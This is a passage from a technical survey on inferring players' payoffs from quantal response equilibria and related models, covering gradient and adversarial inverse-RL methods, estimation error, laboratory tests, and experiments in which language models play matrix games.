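Estimates usually improved with more data, but not always. In rock-paper-scissors, going from 2,000 to 5,000 observations improved the predicted strategies but not the estimated parameters. The same happened in one of the security games where the attacker could strike twice. As in the simulations of Liao and colleagues, predicting the players' behaviour was easier than recovering their payoffs.

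### Gradients in general-sum games

Yu and colleagues extend implicit differentiation to games with many players whose interests may partly align, provided each player's payoff is a sum of terms that each involve at most one other player. Let π list every player's action probabilities, and let the matrix U contain the payoffs (the negative of the cost matrix C in their paper). D is a matrix that shows how logit probabilities respond to payoffs. Its diagonal entries are π(a)(1 − π(a)), and the entry for two different actions a and b of the same player is −π(a)π(b). If the payoffs change by a small amount dU, the equilibrium changes by dπ, where

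$$\Big(I - \tfrac{1}{\tau}DU\Big)\,d\pi = \tfrac{1}{\tau}D\,(dU)\,\pi.$$

The right side is the direct effect of the new payoffs, with everyone else's strategy held fixed. The term DU/τ on the left accounts for the players' responses to one another's changes. In the symmetric stag hunt, solving this equation gives the earlier formula for dp/dx. When the matrix in parentheses has no inverse, or is close to having none, the researchers use a standard approximation to the inverse, so the gradient is only approximate.

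Each round of their algorithm solves for the QRE, takes a step along the gradient, and then moves the cost matrix to the nearest one that satisfies their condition for a unique equilibrium. This last step ensures the next game also has a single solution to differentiate. Even so, the search may stop at payoffs better than any nearby alternative but not the best overall.

Their two demonstrations concern incentive design. In the first, four rovers must cross to opposite sides of a square. Each can go straight, a distance of 2, or follow a semicircle in either direction, a distance of about 3.14. With no added costs, they almost always go straight and collide in the middle. The algorithm finds interaction costs under which they all go round counterclockwise. In the second, it finds costs that lead three drone companies to spread their deliveries almost evenly over nine areas of Austin, instead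 of each serving only its home area. Neither experiment tests whether the algorithm can recover the true payoffs from a record of play.

Chen and colleagues apply a similar method to the Markov games described earlier, in which players move through their own states and affect one another only through rewards. Each player chooses how often to visit each state and take each action there, rather than choosing a policy directly. This makes each player's problem concave, so any local optimum is also a global one. The equilibrium is unique under a condition on the interaction matrix similar to the one for one-shot games.

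The researchers tested the method on two simulated predators chasing a prey around a five-by-five grid. The players' behaviour came from a separate learning algorithm, so it was not guaranteed to be the kind of equilibrium the method assumes. They used 100 trajectories of six steps each and compared their method with a baseline that ignored the interactions between players. After fitting, the squared difference between predicted and observed frequencies was below 1 for their method and above 590 on average for the baseline.

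Chen and colleagues conclude that accounting for the interactions is important, but a model without interactions should be able to fit this data just as well. By Cao and colleagues' formula, some reward function for a single noisy agent can reproduce any policy that gives every action positive probability. Unless the researchers restricted the individual rewards, the baseline could therefore have matched each player's policy exactly. Its poor fit suggests that the search for rewards went wrong, and doesn't show that the players' rewards depended on one another.

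### Adversarial learning and a related equilibrium

Solving the whole game for every guess at the rewards becomes impractical when there are many states or when actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel. In *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and Ermon (2019) avoid solving the game repeatedly by replacing the QRE with a different equilibrium, which they call a logistic stochastic best response equilibrium (LSBRE).

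Suppose the players of a one-shot game take turns revising their actions, each using the logit rule to respond to the others' current actions. The LSBRE is the long-run frequency of each joint action under this process. Because the logit rule gives every action a positive probability, the process can move between any two joint actions, so the long-run frequencies don't depend on where it started. For a given order of turns, the LSBRE is therefore unique at every positive temperature, even in general-sum games. In a Markov game with a fixed last round, the same process defines play in that round, and working backwards defines play in the earlier rounds.

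The difference from a QRE is that players respond to the others' actual *actions*, and not to the probabilities with which they act. Their choices are therefore correlated. In the stag hunt at τ = 1, the two concepts predict:

| Outcome | QRE | LSBRE |
|---|---|---|
| Both play Stag | 88.5% | 81.0% |
| Both play Hare | 0.4% | 11.0% |
| They differ | 11.2% | 8.1% |

At τ = 0.25 the game has three QREs but still only one LSBRE, in which both hunters play Stag 99.97% of the time.

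The order of turns can matter, however. Suppose Row gets 1 for matching, Column gets 1 for differing, and τ is 0.25. The actions at the end of each cycle differ 98% of the time if Column always moves last, and match 98% of the time if Row does. In the QRE, they match half the time.

Yu, Song and Ermon estimate rewards with a pseudo-likelihood, the product of the probabilities of each player's action given what the others did at the same moment. Each of these is a simple logit probability, so they don't need to compute the long-run frequencies. In an LSBRE of the stag hunt at τ = 1, a hunter plays Stag 95.3% of the time when the other plays Stag, and Hare 73.1% of the time when the other plays Hare. The log odds are 3 and 1, which equal the stag and hare gains. One record can therefore be enough to estimate both gains, whereas a QRE gives only one equation for them.

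But the pseudo-likelihood works only if the hunters respond to each other's current actions. In a QRE, each plays Stag 94% of the time regardless of what the other does. An observer who applied the pseudo-likelihood to a record of such play would infer gains of 2.76 and −2.76, the same wrong gains that come from assuming separable rewards, and would conclude that Stag is dominant.

For large problems, the algorithm trains neural networks against each other. One network per player generates actions, and another, the discriminator, tries to tell them apart from the recorded ones. If the generating network takes action a in state s with probability q(a|s), the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the action came from the record is

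$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + q(a\mid s)}.$$

Training adjusts the generating network to produce actions that the discriminator classifies as recorded, and adjusts f so that the discriminator can better tell generated actions from recorded ones. When the two become indistinguishable, D is 1/2 everywhere, so f equals the logarithm of the player's policy. The algorithm splits f into an estimated reward and a second part that absorbs reward shaping. In simulated tasks that mixed cooperation and competition, Yu, Song and Ermon found that the estimated rewards correlated highly with the true ones and that the learned policies imitated the players much better than earlier methods did.

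*Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) later improved on these results with a method called MAMQL. For each player, MAMQL learns the value of every action averaged over what the other players do, and assumes that the player responds to these averages by the logit rule. This is closer to a QRE than to an LSBRE. The averaging also turns each player's problem into a single-agent one, so the method can replace the discriminator with a simpler training objective. In three simulated environments, MAMQL achieved higher average reward, needed less data and recovered rewards more accurately than earlier methods, often by a factor of two to five.

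*Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) uses another relative of the LSBRE, in which both players revise their actions at the same time instead of taking turns. It fits payoffs to the long-run frequencies of this process by maximum likelihood, and tests how well the estimates match the known payoffs in simulated games of chicken.

### How errors grow

Freihaut and Ramponi bound how much errors in the estimated policies and transition probabilities affect the rewards in a general-sum Markov game. Finding the reward for a joint action involves dividing by the probability of the opponents' actions, and the bound includes the same division. If three opponents each independently take a certain action 10% of the time, the probability that they all do so is 0.001, and an error in the player's average reward could become a thousand times larger.

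The paper's bound on the number of observations needed has the fourth power of the smallest action probability in its denominator, so halving that probability multiplies the bound by 16. To see how a fourth power can arise, suppose the smallest probability is π and the observer's estimate of it is wrong by a small amount e. The logarithm in the logit formula is then wrong by about e/π. Dividing by the probability of an equally rare action by the opponent increases the error to about e/π². Since e shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the number of observations, the N needed for a given accuracy grows like 1/π⁴.

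This calculation is pessimistic, because the estimated frequency of a rare action usually has a smaller absolute error than that of a common one. Accounting for this gives a third power, which is still severe. At τ = 1, where the hunters play Hare 5.9% of the time, an observer who knows y needs about 1,200 choices to estimate x with a standard error of 0.1. An observer who knows x needs about 306,000 to estimate y equally well, because y affects a hunter's decisions only through the small chance that the other plays Hare.

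### Too little noise and too much

The amount of data needed depends heavily on the temperature. This table shows roughly how many choices an observer of the stag hunt would need to estimate x with a standard error of 0.1, assuming they know that y = 1. At τ = 0.25, the hunters are in the equilibrium where they nearly always play Stag.

| Temperature τ | Frequency of Hare | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|
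| 0.25 | 0.0006% | 1,000,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.25% | 9,600 |
| 1 | 5.9% | 1,200 |
| 2 | 28% | 1,400 |
| 10 | 47% | 117,000 |
| 100 | 49.7% | 15,500,000 |

At τ = 0.25, Hare appears about once in 163,000 choices, so a record of 10,000 choices has a 94% chance of containing none. The observed frequency of Hare would then be 0, and the equation would give an infinite stag gain. A common remedy is to add half an observation to each count. This gives an estimate of 1.90 with no Hares in 1,000 choices and 2.48 with none in 10,000. These estimates mostly reflect the length of the record and the choice of one half, and the observer can conclude only that x is probably not small.

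Very high temperatures make rewards difficult to estimate because payoffs hardly affect behaviour. At τ = 100, the hunters play Stag 50.3% of the time. If the stag gain doubled from 3 to 6, they would play Stag 50.6% of the time, and detecting the difference would take a very long record of play.

Virk and colleagues' error bound for the weights contains the temperature divided by the smallest action probability. The bound also grows when the equations are nearly redundant, so low temperatures can be a problem even if no action is rare. At τ = 0.1 in the matching pennies game with w = 3 and v = 1, Row plays heads 28.1% of the time and Column plays heads 22.6% of the time. As the temperature falls further, both frequencies approach 25%, and the two equations become the same. At τ = 0.1, overstating Column's frequency by one percentage point changes the estimate of w from 3 to 3.56. At τ =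 1, an equally large error changes it only to 2.93.

An observer usually can't choose how noisy the players are, but an experimenter can raise the stakes, which has the same effect on play as lowering the temperature. If hunters had a temperature of 10, paying them ten times as much would reduce the number of choices needed for the same relative accuracy from about 117,000 to about 1,200, as long as the higher stakes did not change their temperature.

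## Whether agents actually play quantal response equilibria

The methods for recovering rewards from a QRE produce estimates whether or not the players are in one. If the players follow some other rule, these estimates can be badly wrong. A good fit to the observed play does not always show that the players are in a QRE, because a QRE with loosely specified noise can fit almost any behaviour.

### Fitting any behaviour in one game

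Suppose two hunters with the usual gains (x = 3 and y = 1) each play Stag 30% of the time. Stag then has an expected payoff of 0.9 and Hare 0.7, so both hunters usually choose the worse action. This behavior is not a logit QRE at any temperature.

But suppose a random disturbance adds 0.3 to the payoff of Hare with probability 70% and subtracts 0.7 with probability 30%. The disturbance averages zero, and Hare has the higher payoff exactly when it is positive. Each hunter therefore plays Hare 70% of the time in response to the other's actual strategy, which makes their play a QRE.

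The same construction works for any player with two actions. Hold everyone else's strategy at the observed frequencies, so that each action has a fixed expected payoff. Let d be the advantage of the better action, and let p be the observed probability of the worse one. Leave the better action undisturbed, choose any number α greater than d, and disturb the worse action by

$$\varepsilon = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{with probability } p,\\[2pt] -\dfrac{p}{1-p}\,\alpha & \text{with probability } 1-p.\end{cases}$$

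The disturbance has mean pα − pα = 0. The player chooses the worse action exactly when its disturbance is α, which has probability p. With the same construction for every player, the observed strategies are a QRE.

This is the simplest case of the theorem by Haile and colleagues, which covers any number of actions. They also show that smooth disturbances can replace the two-valued ones. The disturbances here are independent but have different distributions. They can instead have the same distribution if they may depend on each other. For the hunters, the disturbance to Stag could be uniform between −1 and 1, and the disturbance to Hare could be 0.6 higher, minus 2 if the result is above 1. Both disturbances are then uniform between −1 and 1, and Hare again wins 70% of the time.

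### What the usual assumptions rule out

The logit form is much more restrictive. With known payoffs, the logit equilibria of almost any game form a set of curves, however many actions there are. If two players have ten actions each, their strategies contain 18 free numbers, but changing the temperature can only move the prediction along these curves.

In small symmetric games, this may not rule out much. If the stag hunters all choose Stag with the same probability, any frequency of Stag below 25% or above 50% is consistent with some temperature.

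Regular QRE, which Goeree and colleagues proposed in reply to an early draft of the theorem, drops the logit formula and keeps only the four conditions that guarantee the own-payoff effect in matching pennies. One of them, monotonicity, requires better actions to be more likely than worse ones, which excludes the hunters who play Stag 30% of the time. In the asymmetric matching pennies game where Row gets 9 for matching on heads, the models allow the following:

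| Model | Row plays heads | Column plays heads |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Logit QRE, one temperature | A single curve from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.1) | |
| Regular QRE | Anything between 0.5 and 1 | Anything between 0.1 and 0.5 |
| QRE with unrestricted disturbances | Anything between 0 and 1 | Anything between 0 and 1 |

Regular QRE therefore excludes four fifths of the possible combinations in this game.

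QRE also becomes testable if we assume that the disturbances keep the same distribution when the payoffs change. If one action's expected payoff rises relative to all the others, the player must choose it at least as often as before. Haile and colleagues also suggest testing QRE by removing actions. If hunters can choose Stag, Hare or Boar, removing Boar should not make Stag less likely, as long as the opponent's play stays the same.

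### When the payoffs are also unknown

A laboratory experimenter chooses the payoffs and can therefore check whether players choose better actions more often. An observer trying to infer the payoffs cannot make this check. Haile and colleagues point out that, under either of the weaker assumptions about disturbances, play in a single game contains no information about unknown payoffs.

Assuming the logit form makes the payoffs partly recoverable, as earlier sections showed, but it still doesn't make the assumption testable. For any observed strategies with positive probabilities, suppose that player i receives

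$$u_i(a) = \tau\log\pi_i(a)$$

for action a, whatever the others do. The observed strategies are then a logit QRE. Even requiring the game to be zero-sum doesn't help, because Row's payoff could be τ log π_R(a) − τ log π_C(b). So if an observer can choose the payoffs freely, a perfect fit to one game is guaranteed.

The observer can test the model by restricting the payoffs, for example to depend on a few known features, with fewer unknown weights than equations. Removing an action is particularly useful because the test doesn't require knowing any payoffs, but it is difficult to keep the opponent's play unchanged. Haile and colleagues suggest using games in which the opponent's payoffs don't depend on the player's action, or in which the player moves first and the opponent responds.

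### Laboratory experiments

McKelvey and Palfrey fitted the logit model to several existing experiments. One was the matching pennies experiment with a prize of 4, which Ochs ran. Turocy replicated the fits, which estimate a separate temperature for each block of rounds. The temperatures here are in 1982 US cents:

| Rounds | Observed heads (Row, Column) | Fitted heads (Row, Column) | Temperature τ |
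|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 0.527, 0.366 | 0.616, 0.383 | 0.54 |
| 17–32 | 0.573, 0.393 | 0.610, 0.405 | 0.64 |
| 33–48 | 0.610, 0.302 | 0.614, 0.301 | 0.30 |
| 49–52 | 0.455, 0.285 | 0.500, 0.200 | Almost 0 |

The fit is excellent in rounds 33–48. In the first block, QRE explains why Column plays heads more often than in the Nash equilibrium, but it overstates Row's frequency by nine percentage points. (Turocy couldn't reproduce the original log-likelihood for this block, getting −2,796 instead of −1,747. Counting 1,280 plays per player instead of Turocy's 2,048 would explain the difference, and wouldn't change the fitted temperature.)

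In the last four rounds, both players more often chose the action with the lower expected payoff, so no regular QRE fits the frequencies exactly. Row's frequency is close enough to one half that this could be chance, but it makes two estimation methods disagree. The method that solves for the equilibrium gives a temperature of almost 0, which implies almost perfectly rational players, while a two-step method that uses the observed frequencies gives an infinite temperature, which implies completely random play.

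The temperature also varies between games. McKelvey and Palfrey's estimates correspond to about 0.8 cents in an experiment by O'Neill and 4 cents in one by Rapoport and Boebel. This matters because predicting play in a new game requires knowing its temperature.

McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey (1999), in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*, tested whether larger payoffs make play more precise, as the logit model predicts if the temperature is fixed. They used asymmetric games in which the only Nash equilibrium is mixed, and found little support for the prediction. According to Haile and colleagues, a single temperature for both players failed to fit the data. A version that allowed the players' temperatures to differ fit significantly better.

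Differences between people can make the temperature seem to depend on the stakes. *Homogeneity Bias* points out that researchers usually estimate one logit parameter for a pool of subjects. Suppose half the subjects have τ = 0.25 and half have τ = 2. If one action is worth 1 more than another, the pool chooses it 80% of the time, which implies a single temperature of 0.71. If the difference triples, the pool chooses the better action 91% of the time, which implies a temperature of 1.3. The estimate rises even though no individual's temperature has changed, because the subjects with τ = 0.25 were already choosing the better action almost every time.

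An experimenter who raises the stakes to get more informative data should therefore re-estimate the temperature. Other evidence is mixed on whether the distribution of disturbances stays fixed when payoffs change. Haile and colleagues cite a study of the traveller's dilemma in which one fixed distribution explained how claims changed with the bonus. They also cite an auction study that formally rejected a fixed distribution, and work in which a fixed distribution predicted play poorly across different games.

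Some newer tests avoid the logit formula. In *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, Friedman and Mauersberger (2022) add to regular QRE the assumptions that players share the same response rule and that the names of the actions don't matter. When each player has two actions, the player with more at stake must then mix less evenly. The added assumptions more than halve the range of predictions in their examples. On two sets of matching pennies experiments, including the one by McKelvey and colleagues, the restricted model performed nearly as well as regular QRE. The exceptions looked like cases where one player was noisier than the other, perhaps because that player's decision was more complex.

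Regular QRE can also fail. Friedman and Gonçalves (2023), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with a Continuum of Types*, reanalysed an experiment in which players with privately known strengths chose whether to fight or compromise. Under any regular QRE, a player whose strength leads them to choose each action half the time expects the same payoff from both. In the data, one action had a strictly higher expected payoff for such players, which is evidence against every regular QRE, including the logit version.

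### Players with wrong beliefs

Some models drop the assumption that players have correct beliefs about one another, rather than changing the form of the noise. In a level-k model, a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player responds to level 0, and a level-2 player responds to level 1. The responses can be noisy, as in QRE. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) explains that in a cognitive hierarchy, a slightly different model, a player's belief averages over all lower levels.

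Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of such models in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*. They collected 93,460 choices by 4,673 people in 2,416 two-by-two games. Each person played 20 different games against different opponents, with no feedback between games. They scored each model on data not used for fitting, by the share of a neural network's improvement over random guessing that the model achieved.

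Nash equilibrium scored 22%, while a model of risk-averse level-1 players with noisy responses scored 82%. A level-2 model scored 96%, using a neural network to set both the player's own noise and the noise the player expected from the opponent in each game. The network computed these values from the payoff table, so the model could also make predictions for games outside the training data.

The main comparison doesn't include QRE, so it doesn't show how much worse QRE performs than these models. But some of the estimates conflict with QRE's assumption that players have correct beliefs about how their opponents will play. The average precision, or inverse temperature, was 9.28 for players' own responses and 1.09 for the responses they expected from opponents, so players seemed to think others' choices were much noisier than their own.

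Noise also depended on the game. Zhu and colleagues built an index of complexity from features of the payoff table, such as how many steps of reasoning a player needs to find the equilibrium. In a follow-up experiment with 500 new games, the index correlated modestly with how long people took (0.23) and how uncertain they felt (0.24).

This experiment is a hard test for any equilibrium model, because people had no chance to learn how others play. Correct beliefs are more plausible among drivers who have used the same junction for years. Every game in the experiment also had at least one pure Nash equilibrium, which excludes games like matching pennies.

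M equilibrium, introduced by Goeree and Louis, relaxes the requirement that beliefs be correct in a different way. Players choose an action more often the better they believe it to be. Their beliefs about opponents can be wrong, as long as those beliefs rank the actions in the same order as the opponents' actual play does. For example, a stag hunter might play Stag 60% of the time while believing that the other hunter plays it only 30% of the time. This is consistent with M equilibrium because Stag is the better action under both the belief and the other hunter's actual play.

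Friedman and Mauersberger note that the M equilibria of a game, taken together, allow exactly the same choices as regular QRE. Choices in a single game therefore can't show which of the two is right. An experimenter would also have to ask players what they expect, or change what they know.

An observer who makes weaker assumptions learns less about rewards. If both hunters play Stag 94% of the time, logit QRE at a known temperature gives an equation relating x and y. M equilibrium implies only that Stag is the better action, which means that x is more than about 0.06y.

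### Language models

Language models are convenient subjects for these tests because researchers can repeat the same decision many times from a fresh start. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) gave six models an asymmetric matching pennies game. The row player's prize for one kind of match was 2, 4 or 8 times a base amount, and the other payoffs stayed the same.

When playing as Row and reasoning before answering, all six models responded to their own prize. With the largest prize, they chose the matching action in 95% to 99.7% of replies, compared with 96% for people in an earlier experiment. QRE predicts this own-payoff effect, but Nash equilibrium doesn't.

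But the models weren't really mixing. With the smallest prize, where the two actions are equally good in equilibrium, Google's Gemma 4 chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. Foster used both orders equally often, so each action's overall frequency was exactly one half. An observer who pooled the replies would infer that the actions were equally good, but one who saw only a single order would infer a huge payoff for whichever action came first.

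The logit prediction about stakes did no better than it had with people. Raising all the prizes tenfold changed no model's average choice frequency by more than 4.4 percentage points. (The prizes were hypothetical, and many of the choices were already close to 0% or 100%.)

When Claude Haiku 5.5 had access to a random number generator, it used it for nearly every decision, and its average distance from the equilibrium frequencies fell to 2.2 percentage points. Exact equilibrium play would have had an average distance of about 1.9 points by chance. A model that looks like a noisy responder without the tool can therefore look like a Nash player when it has one.

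Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, compared how well logit QRE fits people and language models. They used 12 two-by-two games that Selten and Chmura had run with people, and collected 201,600 decisions from six versions of GPT-5. They measured fit by KL divergence, where lower values mean a better fit.

| Players | Logit QRE | Correlated QRE |
|---|---|---|
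| People against people | 0.0093 | 0.0040 |
| Language models against language models | 0.243 | 0.235 |

Logit QRE fits language models much worse than it fits people, even with a separate temperature for each game and pair of models. On a geometric average, it gave the observed outcomes 99% of their actual probability for people, but only 78% for language models.

The alternative, correlated QRE, is the most random joint behaviour in which no player could gain more than a set limit by deviating from an action. It allows players' choices to be correlated, and it has a separate adjustable limit for each action of each player, or four in a two-by-two game, compared with a single temperature for logit QRE. Since Zhao and colleagues fitted and scored the models on the same data, we should expect some of the improvement to come from the extra parameters. The improvement doesn't show that correlated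 QRE would predict new games better.

Fitting a temperature to a language model also requires the right payoffs. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) discloses that its fits to a bluffing game assumed a bonus of 2 for bluffing that the game didn't include. Such an estimate describes how sharply the model responds to the assumed payoffs, which may not be the ones it faces.

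### What a wrong belief does to the inferred reward

Suppose both stag hunters respond by the logit rule with τ = 1, but each believes that the other plays Stag with probability b. They actually play it with probability p, where

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = bx-(1-b)y.$$

An observer who assumes QRE, and knows τ and y, replaces b with p in this equation and infers

$$\hat x = \frac{bx-(p-b)y}{p}.$$

If b = p, the hunters' beliefs are correct and the formula gives the true x. With x = 3 and y = 1, other beliefs lead to these errors:

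| Believed chance of Stag | Actual frequency of Stag | Inferred stag gain |
|---|---|---|
| 94% (correct) | 94% | 3.00 |
| 50% | 73% | 1.74 |
| 25% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 5% | 31% | −0.35 |

A hunter with b = 50% is a level-1 player. The observer attributes the hunter's caution to a low stag gain, when it comes from underestimating how likely the other hunter is to hunt stag. With b = 5%, the observer would conclude that the hunters prefer not to hunt stag together.

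All of these inferred games fit the observed frequencies perfectly, and at τ = 1 each has a unique QRE. More rounds of the same game would make the estimate more precise without correcting the mistake. Testing the model on held-out rounds wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because the hunters would keep playing Stag at the same rate.

Held-out *games* would be more useful. Suppose the hare gain rises from 1 to 2, and each hunter still believes the other is equally likely to choose either action. They now play Stag 62% of the time. An observer who had inferred x = 1.74 would predict 27%. Fitting QRE to the new record gives x = 2.02, and the disagreement between the two estimates suggests that something is wrong with the model. A level-1 model gives x = 3 in both games.

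Level-1 play is not a safe default assumption for the observer. If the hunters were actually in a QRE and played Stag 94% of the time, a level-1 model would give a stag gain of 6.5.

Telling each level-1 hunter how often the other has been playing Stag would also help. Their frequency of Stag would rise from 73% to 87%, whereas it would not change if their beliefs were already correct. If they kept receiving updated frequencies, it would approach the QRE value of 94%. An observer could look for a similar drift in long records, although a falling temperature could also cause one.

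A programmed opponent with a known strategy allows a stronger test, because the observer knows what the player should believe. The observer can estimate x from the player's responses and check whether the same value explains how the players play against each other. For language models, another easy check is whether reordering or renaming the actions changes the choices, since neither affects the payoffs.
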